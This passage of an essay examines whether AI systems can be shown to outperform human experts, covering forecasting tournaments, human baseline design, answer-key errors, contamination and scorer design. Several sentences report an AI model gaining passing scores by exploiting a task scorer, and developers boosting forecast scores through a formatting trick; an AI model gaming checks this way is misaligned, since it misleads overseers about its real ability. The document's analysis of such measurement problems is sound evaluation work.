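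The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and another gives it 80%. They score 0.09 and 0.04 if it rains, and 0.49 and 0.64 if it stays dry. If the true chance is 70%, their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. Any other forecast q raises the expected score by (q − 0.7)² above 0.21, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe.

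A forecaster is calibrated if events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament came out yes, so a program that answered 33% every time would have been well calibrated without using any information about individual questions. Its Brier score would have been about 0.22. To get a better (lower) score, a forecaster must give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

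If the two rain forecasters answered 50 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would still win by luck about 22% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a similar calculation, in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. It would take over 300 questions to tell the rain forecasters apart with the usual statistical confidence.

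Related questions make the problem worse, because fifteen questions about whether mpox will reach fifteen countries may all depend on the same outbreak. In 2024, Metaculus proposed giving each question in a logically related group of N a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so that three related questions count as 1.5 questions and sixty-four count as about six. Applying the weights to results so far moved one program from 13th place to 6th. Another ranked 40th among the programs but first against the professionals, partly because the professionals had skipped a question on which it had given a 1% chance to an event that happened.

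### AI against the best forecasters

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, with ten AI programs on 99 questions. It picked the programs by their results on 198 other questions, so no program could get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The programs forecast during the last hour and a half.

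Metaculus combined each side's forecasts and scored the AI team by 100 × ln(a/h), where a and h are the probabilities that the AI team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the AI team gives an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 75% and it occurs, the score is about −22. The AI team averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), which means roughly that its probability for the actual outcome was typically about 99% of the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03 over 93 questions, which corresponds to about 82%.

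The humans' lead has since shrunk further. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the AI team at −0.26, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). Four individual professionals still beat every program in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

Even under this design, AI developers could raise their programs' scores without making the forecasts more accurate. On some questions with whole-number answers, they put all their programs' probability on whole numbers, which people could not easily do by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it discovered this.

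On 5 September 2026, an AI program won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI programs, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI programs also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best. With so many entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as skilful, so three places in the top five are better evidence of AI's strength than the win. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written before the final result, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen likened such successes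 to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, a name that comes from tournaments in which a small group predicted world events far better than most people. It takes market questions from prediction sites and dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes the score as running from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty.

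When ForecastBench began, superforecasters answered 200 questions and clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI). Cassi's system had also passed the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. In April, superforecasters had led on those questions with a Brier score of about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Those scores are equivalent to being off on every question by about 20 percentage points for the superforecasters and about 24 for the AI.

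Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The two sides therefore answered different questions, and their scores can be compared only through a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The superforecasters' record includes only 57 resolved market questions, compared with 521 from datasets. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

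A high p-value cannot show that two forecasters are equal, because a small test can also miss a real difference. Still, AI systems and human forecasters in the Metaculus tournaments answered the same questions at nearly the same time, and the results agree with ForecastBench's. Together, they support rough parity between the best AI systems and top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They don't yet support the claim that AI is more accurate, and they provide little evidence about forecasts years ahead.

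They also leave out many of the questions that matter most to people making decisions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. If the city doesn't cut the budget, no outcome shows which forecaster was right.

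### Outcomes that nobody sees

The same gap appears wherever a human decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. A hospital usually takes a biopsy only when someone finds a scan suspicious, so a tumour the radiologist missed may count as a healthy result. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and their colleagues call this the selective labels problem.

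Missing outcomes can make an AI look better or worse than it is. Suppose a program flags a scan that the radiologist cleared, and nobody takes a biopsy. Scoring the patient as healthy penalizes the program for what may have been a correct warning. Leaving the case out removes the kind of disagreement that would show which judge is better. Filling in the answer from similar patients can favour the program, because the radiologist may have cleared this patient for a good reason that isn't in the data.

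Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and three colleagues faced this problem in a 2018 study of bail. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant or jail them until trial. At the time, state law directed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Their data covered 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released had missed a court date. Nobody could know how many of the jailed defendants would have missed one if released.

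The team trained a program to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and past record, then tested it on cases it had not seen. Some of the team's evidence did not depend on guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. On the face of it, the judges had treated many very risky people as safe.

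That alone doesn't show that the program would have chosen better overall. The researchers could test this because cases reached judges more or less at random, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants, and because some judges were much more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, since they knew the outcomes for all of them. They let the program jail the riskiest of these people until its release rate matched that of stricter judges, and then compared the number of missed court dates under the program with the number under those judges.

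For example, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 850, of whom 130 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 750, of whom 105 fail to appear. The program takes the lenient judge's 850 and jails the 100 it considers riskiest. If 45 of those 100 missed their court dates, 85 failures remain among the 750 still free, compared with the strict judge's 105. The researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done, because the program jails only people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. In the actual data, the program also reduced failures by more than the stricter judges had at the same release rate.

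The study's best-known figures have weaker support. The team estimated that if the program had made every decision, it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. To get these figures, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. If judges notice warning signs in court that the records omit, the true gains would be smaller.

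The team also tried a version of Goldberg's experiment. A model trained only to predict the judges' own release decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of what the judges added to the recorded facts was noise. But court judges may also care about harms other than missed court dates, and a program that predicts only missed court dates could look better by ignoring those harms. The team therefore repeated the analysis with other outcomes, including arrests for violent crime, and still found gains.

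The method requires that cases reach judges at random and that some judges be stricter than others. It can test only the program's decisions to jail people, because nobody knows what those jailed by even the lenient judges would have done if released. A hospital could use the method to compare a program with radiologists if scans reached them at random and some ordered many more biopsies than others. The hospital still wouldn't find out about tumours in patients whom even the most cautious radiologist sent home.

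## What makes a comparison with human experts fair?

Even with an independent standard, a comparison can mislead if the people took a different test from the AI or took it under worse conditions. The human baseline is also a measurement and can go wrong in as many ways as the AI's score.

### The SuperGLUE baselines

By 2023, the best programs outscored people on six of the ten language tests in SuperGLUE. But Tedeschi and colleagues found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that on almost all of the ten tests, people had answered only a sample of the questions given to the programs. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total.

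A random sample of 100 questions needn't favour either side, but it gives an imprecise score. People got 89% of the BoolQ sample right, and the five leading programs scored between 90.5% and 92.4% on the full test. The 95% confidence interval for the human score, meaning the range of true scores reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 83% to 95% and includes all five programs' scores.

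The scoring rules also varied from test to test. SQuAD1.1, a separate reading test, measured human performance by scoring one worker's answer against those of other workers. A worker could lose credit for choosing a slightly different but equally good stretch of text, so this method probably understated how well people read.

Pay for the human participants ranged from $23.75 an hour on several SuperGLUE tests to $3.60 an hour on another, ReCoRD. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay partly explains the programs' large lead on ReCoRD, although they did not test this by paying people more. They concluded that nobody had good evidence that the programs outperformed people or that people were still better.

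Other evaluations besides SuperGLUE also had poor human baselines. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They used it to review 115 existing baselines and judged that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to show how much people and AI systems differ.

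### Equal conditions

Several tests published in 2026 measure human performance more carefully. For *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand industrial machines from recorded signals, one expert answered the same 60 questions as the models, and the same program graded all the answers. The expert scored 91.7%, counting partial credit. That is enough to show that the questions can be answered, which was the main purpose of testing a human. But one person's score is weak evidence of how experts usually do, and the paper still draws conclusions about "human experts" in general.

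Experts also need questions from their own field. *SciPredict* (2026) asks models and scientists to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. It matched each scientist to questions in their specialty, because a chemist's guesses about biology would lower the expert score without showing how well biologists predict. The scientists answered every question twice, the second time with the background material that the models also received.

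*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, checked the experts' résumés and required both laboratory and programming experience. It paid $200 for each task finished within a five-hour limit, or at least $40 an hour, about eleven times the ReCoRD rate. A flat fee rewards experts for finishing, whether or not they are right, so a bonus for accuracy would have given them a better reason to keep checking their work.

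*ABC-Bench* also barred the experts from using AI, and the organizers enforced the rule by reviewing screenshots and comparing submissions with AI-written answers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), however, allowed AI help. It has people and an AI agent build software for a simulated business user, and the two people on each task could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks.

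Whether a fair comparison lets the experts use AI depends on the claim. Someone who wants to show that an AI system outperforms unaided experts should test the experts without AI. An employer considering replacing its experts needs to know how well they perform with everything they use at work, which now often includes AI. Testing physicians without their textbooks and colleagues raises the same problem.

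### How many questions and how many people?

Suppose an AI system gets 85% of 100 questions right, and an expert gets 78% of another 100 right. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is

√(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100)

or about 5.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the observed lead of 7 points, from about −4 to +18. The AI could be far better than the expert or slightly worse. With 1,000 questions each, the interval shrinks to about +4 to +10, and chance in the choice of questions no longer explains the lead.

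Giving both sides the same questions makes a small test more informative. It removes the risk that one side gets an easier set, and questions that everybody finds hard no longer add noise. Only the questions that exactly one side gets right affect the difference. If the AI alone is right on b of the n questions and the expert alone is right on c, the AI's lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

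√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the AI and the expert both miss the same 10 of the 100 questions, the AI misses 5 that the expert gets right, and the expert misses 12 that the AI gets right. The AI's lead is still 7 points, but the interval narrows to about −1 to +15. To reach that precision with separate sets, each side would have to answer about 180 questions.

These intervals compare the AI with one expert. A claim about experts in general also has to allow for differences between people, and asking more questions doesn't help with that. Suppose five experts each answer the same 1,000 questions and score 66%, 72%, 78%, 84% and 90%. Their average is 78%, as before, but with only five people who differ this much, the average for the whole profession could plausibly lie anywhere from 66% to 90%. An AI that scores 85% then leads the average expert by somewhere between −5 and +19 points, which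 is less certain than the 100-question result against a single person. With 20 experts who vary to the same degree, the interval would be about +3 to +11.

Researchers use a power calculation before a study to work out how much data they need to detect a difference of a given size. In this example, they would need about 17 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 7 points. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) repeat Wei and colleagues' advice to choose the number of participants this way, and note that human baselines in machine learning often come from too few people.

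### The average expert or the best attempt?

Researchers who test several people have to decide which score represents human performance. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about forty outstanding mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 very hard problems. o4-mini-medium, then the strongest AI system on this test, scored 22%, which was higher than the average team's score but lower than the combined score of all the teams. The combined score counted a problem as solved if at least one team had solved it.

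The combined score is a demanding standard because it rises with the number of teams. If eight teams each solved 20% of the problems independently, their combined score would be 83%, because it counts every problem that at least one team solved. Real teams tend to solve the same easier problems, so their combined score rises more slowly, but it is still higher than any single team's. A matching figure for the AI would count every problem that it solved in at least one of eight attempts. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers, which would let readers work out the average, the best and the majority vote.

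*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best human attempt at each task for its comparison. It measures how well a researcher chooses and interprets AI experiments rather than how often a judge's verdicts are correct, but its human comparison is unusually well designed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and assigned at least two to each of eight research problems. Before starting, each researcher spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review.

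People and AI models worked under the same rules. They described the experiments they wanted, and an AI coding agent ran them without being told whether a person or a model had asked. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI processor, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The human researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the best human attempt took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), the highest of the 20 models in the study. It refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for all models barely changed its score.

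Opus 5.5 reached good solutions much faster than the experts did, but its final results were only slightly better than theirs. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1, it averaged 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31).

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt with each model's average over six runs, which makes the human baseline harder to beat. If a model were exactly as good as the experts and just as variable, a single run would beat the best of three experts on a problem only a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than its lead over this baseline. But the best of two or three recruits may be much weaker than the best researcher in the field. The baseline also rises with the number of participants. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations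 above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54.

The confidence intervals also leave out differences between experts. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for variation between problems and between runs of a model, but treated the human attempts as fixed. A different group of experts might have done better or worse. The interval for Opus 5.5's compute multiplier starts at 1.15, only a little above parity, so allowing for differences between experts could make it uncertain whether the model was ahead. The multiplier is also partly indirect, because they compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and then converted the result into human terms.

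The humans and Opus 5.5 had equal computing time, but an average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, while an average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the model might do even better with equal spending. The human researchers, however, had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. A monitoring program rejected about 5.6 experiment requests per human attempt, usually because they were too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The humans' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten, so practice evidently helped. The rejections used no computing time, and none of the experts reached the overall time limit, so the rejections probably did not put them at much of a disadvantage.

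### What a report has to disclose

Readers can judge choices like these only if they know about them. STREAM is a standard for how AI developers report tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For tests with a human baseline, it sets two levels of disclosure:

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
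| Scores | The human results | The uncertainty, and any differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and how long they actually spent |

A developer has to include these details in its own report, even if another team tested the people. If there is no human baseline, the developer has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented group of 15 experts, who average 62% with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A reader who saw only the average might think a model scoring 70% had clearly beaten the experts, although 70% falls inside that interval.

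STREAM assesses how well developers report a test, so a developer that openly describes a poor baseline can still get full credit. If the experts in a baseline were rushed or had little reason to try, their low score will make a model look more dangerous in a safety report and more impressive in an advertisement.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports that AI developers had published before the standard existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison with experts matters far more for assessing the risk than the improvement over the previous Gemini.

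Reed and colleagues point out that one of those comparisons was unequal. In the Virology Capabilities Test, people or models must find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Gemini had to choose the one correct answer to each question, while the experts had taken a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. OpenAI's o3 and o1 models both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35% on the harder one. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a model could appear to lead equally able people by 15 points or more simply because the people had taken the harder version.

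Some test designers choose not to include a human baseline. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, estimates how long a person would need for each spreadsheet but gives no human pass rate, because that rate would depend on the modellers' experience, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. This is a good reason to avoid calling any single figure the human level, but researchers can still measure people under one realistic set of conditions and state what those conditions were. A firm deciding whether to trust an AI system over its own analysts would need to know how often those analysts get the spreadsheet right under their usual deadlines and reviews.

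## What does a score above experts on a benchmark establish?

Suppose an AI system and a fair sample of experts take the same test under the same conditions, and the AI scores higher. That shows only that the AI gave more of the recorded answers to those particular questions. To conclude that it judges better in the domain, we also need to know that:

- the answer key is correct
- the AI did not see the questions or their answers in training
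- the test measures the ability that its makers say it measures, which psychologists call construct validity
- the questions represent the work that people in the domain do.

Three benchmarks show how hard it is to meet all four conditions at once. GPQA has a carefully checked key, but its questions are public. FrontierMath's problems are private, but many contained errors. GDPval uses realistic work but has no answer key.

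### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a multiple-choice test of biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. People who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Another expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert tried the new version. Three experts in other fields also tried each question. They could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

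The expert checkers scored 65%, the share of questions on which they chose the writer's answer. Experts make mistakes on questions this hard, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the key was wrong. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the checkers' own comments explained how they had gone wrong. Counting those cases as agreement gives 74%, an estimate of how much of the key experts would accept after seeing their mistakes.

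Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein's team chose questions that both experts had answered correctly, or that one had answered correctly and the other had missed through a clear mistake. Most non-experts also had to have answered them incorrectly. This selection makes the answer key more trustworthy but complicates the comparison with people. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* sets models' Diamond scores beside the experts' 65%, which comes from the full GPQA collection. Those experts' scores on Diamond wouldn't be a fair baseline either, since the questions were selected partly because they had answered them correctly. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* gives an expert baseline of 69.7%, and other published figures go as high as 81%.

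GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first among the models Vals AI tested, at 95.45%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning the leading scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

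Errors in the answer key could explain the AI's lead only if they were common. Suppose a share k of the recorded answers is wrong. In the worst case for the AI, it matched every wrong answer, while the experts answered all those questions correctly and were marked wrong. The AI's true accuracy is then 96.3% − k, and the experts' is 69.7% + k, so the AI still leads if k is below 13.3%. With the 81% baseline, the limit is about 7.7%.

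The real error rate is probably lower than either limit. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions where stronger models tend to agree on an answer the key marks wrong, and flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analyzed. Some of the six may be sound, because GPQA's writers designed the wrong answers to be tempting. But the method would miss any error the models share with the key. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2025 audit by Epoch AI that found the large majority of Diamond questions valid.

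Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in training data, is harder to rule out. If a model has memorized a share c of the answers and gets a share a of the other questions right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

A model only as good as the experts, who scored 69.7%, would need to have memorized about 88% of the answers to score 96.3%. That would be a lot, but the questions and answers have circulated since 2023, so tests with new questions give better evidence.

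### When the key or the scorer is wrong

Many benchmarks have been checked less than GPQA. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, have errors in the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistics to flag suspicious questions on several benchmarks, and manual checks confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious. Some keys treated a percentage change as a fixed amount. For example, a car worth $20,000 that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $14,580 after three years, but a key that subtracts $2,000 a year gives $14,000 and marks the right answer wrong. Automatic graders also rejected correct answers because of their format.

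Errors in a benchmark matter most when models score near the top of the scale. *From Small to Large* (2026) studied medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong according to the answer key. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the key without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend the key wherever Opus objected. The objection held up in 59 of the 94 cases, so many of the models' apparent mistakes may have been faults in the questions. But the audit relied on AI, which may make the same mistakes as the tested models, so clinicians need to confirm its findings.

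SWE-bench Verified shows how errors in a benchmark can lower a score and contamination can raise it. The benchmark gives models real software faults to fix and runs a set of tests on each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark), had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

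The flawed tests lower the scores of models that solve the problems properly. Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that remembers the original fix scores higher and may even pass a flawed test by reproducing some detail that the problem did not require. If all 82 flawed tests rejected every solution except the original one, a programmer who had not seen the fixes could score at most about 84%, and a higher score would be evidence of memory rather than skill.

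A scorer can also reward cheating. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not regard the estimates as robust.

Suppose a model tries 20 tasks of a certain length. It completes 9 legitimately, fails 7, and gets a passing score on the other 4 by exploiting the scorer. Its success rate is 65% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 56% if the evaluators leave those attempts out, so the choice of method determines whether the model scores above 50%. An employer who needs working software should count cheating as failure, but that may underestimate what the model could have done if cheating had been impossible.

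### FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to prevent contamination and make grading simple. Mathematicians write original problems, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that is easy for a computer to check and hard to guess. But OpenAI commissioned the original set and has access to most of it.

Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems and has 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

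Keeping a problem private does not make its recorded answer correct, and it prevents outsiders from finding the mistake. If all the errors had made the recorded answers wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the old version. Some errors may have been less serious, but the earlier scores are still hard to interpret. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 51.7% on the three easier tiers before the correction, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct. Part of the rise in Tier 4 scores may also come from better questions rather than better models.

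Astra's result is strong evidence that it can solve very hard problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't measure a lead over experts. The teams in the MIT contest worked on different FrontierMath problems, before the correction. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems also supplied the answers, usually with far more time and knowledge of their specialty. A perfect score means the AI matched what those specialists had worked out between them. Each of them would probably score lower alone on the whole set, though nobody has tested this.

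### Why exams work for people

A medical licensing exam has a few hundred questions, and doctors seeing real patients don't get four possible diagnoses to choose from. Passing is still good evidence of a person's abilities. Nobody can memorize millions of practice questions, so a candidate who does well has probably learned some medicine. The exam doesn't need to test whether she can hold a conversation, notice that a patient is frightened or remember what happened yesterday, because nearly everyone who passes can do these things.

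We can't assume that an AI system with a high test score has the other skills that come with that score in people. Burden points out that a test can be valid for one group and invalid for another. A dog has some intelligence but would get no marks on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. A test designed for people can also overrate an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which models passed tests of a concept but failed to use it correctly. Even if 95% of people who pass an exam can take a medical history, someone has to test separately whether the same is true of programs that pass it.

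Test scores are still some evidence of an AI's wider abilities. In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, argues that we can expect a model that does well on GPQA Diamond to answer similar self-contained science questions. He adds that coding models have proved useful on work well beyond the published tests. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is more cautious, saying that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy much more than such systems did. The two claims are compatible, because answering difficult science questions is only a small part of what scientists do.

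### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to ordinary work. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and each requires a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks. Professionals also compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. In 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to *AI Benchmark Update*.

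That figure may not show that the AI outperformed the experts, because OpenAI's usual measure for GDPval adds ties to wins. If graders preferred the AI's work in 15.1% of cases, preferred the expert's in 15.1% and called the rest ties, the AI would score 84.9% while only matching the experts. With few ties, the same score would mean a large lead. A claim that the AI is better therefore needs separate figures for wins, ties and losses.

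OpenAI also put agreement between the human graders at only about 71%. Random disagreement pulls results towards an even split, so it would usually make a real lead look smaller. But as in any blind preference test, a shared taste for polished formatting could create a lead, and a consultant's report has no answer key to check the graders' preferences against.

GDPval's tasks are also better defined than real jobs. In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham says the model receives a clear assignment and the documents it needs. An employee often has to work out what the client wants, find the right files and deal with a change of plan. Burnham compares saturating such a test to AI's ability to fix isolated software faults, which has changed programmers' work without replacing them.

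Whether AI or human experts score higher can depend on the length of the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a comparison on AI research tasks in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now well out of date, so we can't infer from this result which would score higher today, but it does show that a lead on short tasks may disappear on longer ones.

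People who choose AI systems seem to know this. In *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development and policy. They found that a low score could stop an organization from using a model, but a high score was not enough to get it adopted. They also describe an earlier study of five AI tools at an American hospital, none of which worked as well as their accuracy against expert-made labels had led people to expect.

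### New questions and outside graders

Some tests avoid most of these faults. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, sets six new problems each year, so their solutions can't be in a model's training data. Contestants write full proofs, so they can't get full marks by guessing a final number. Two judges score each solution using detailed guidelines and then defend their assessment in discussion with others.

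At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, the silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems ran for days. A year later, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35, the gold-medal standard, working from the original wording within the students' time limit. According to Epoch AI's Burnham, Google submitted the solutions anonymously and the judges graded them by the same process as the students' work. He considers this a model for other tests, and suggests entering AI-written stories in fiction contests and submitting AI-written papers for academic review.

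The olympiad result largely avoids the problems of memorized questions, faulty answer keys and a developer marking its own work. But it covers only six problems, and five students got perfect scores that year. The problems are also more like one another than like mathematical research, because every contestant knows that a fairly short solution exists. First Proof partly addresses this objection by using research problems, but it had only ten.

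Epoch AI goes further with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that no mathematician has solved but whose solutions a program can check. An AI that solves one has done research that mathematicians wanted, so the test clearly represents real work. But this approach requires work whose results a program can check, which a doctor's advice to a patient with several illnesses rarely is.

### Developers' scores and outside scores

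Most of the headline results come from the companies whose models did well. Self-reporting doesn't seem to have distorted GPQA scores much. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models, one per developer, with its own tests and found no significant differences. GPT-5, for instance, scored 85.7% in OpenAI's tests and 84.5% in Epoch's.

Epoch's comparison could have missed small exaggerations, since a gap had to be about four to six points to count as significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and those seven were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. Chance could explain that gap, and even if it was real, it would hardly matter beside a lead of more than twenty points over experts.

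How evaluators run a benchmark can affect whether a model scores above experts. UK Government BEIS reports that GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, while Vals AI reports 86.62% for the same model on the same 198 questions, probably because the settings differed, such as how much the model could reason before answering. The first score is 4.5 points below the 69.7% expert baseline, and the second is about 17 points above it.

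Outsiders can repeat a multiple-choice test cheaply, but checking a GDPval score against human work requires hiring professionals in dozens of occupations. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, but it ranks models by comparing their work with that of other models, so it can't confirm that GPT-5.5 does as well as people. OpenAI designed GDPval and reported the 84.9% itself, so that score is weaker evidence than the independently measured 96.3% on GPQA, even though GDPval's tasks are much closer to the work professionals do.

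## Can a system be shown to beat humans when humans supply the answer key?

Many benchmarks rely solely on people for their correct answers. Researchers pay several people, called annotators, to label each item, and treat the majority's label as correct. No system can then score as more accurate than the labels. Suppose the key to 100 questions contains 10 mistakes. An AI that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while one that matches the key, including its mistakes, scores 100%.

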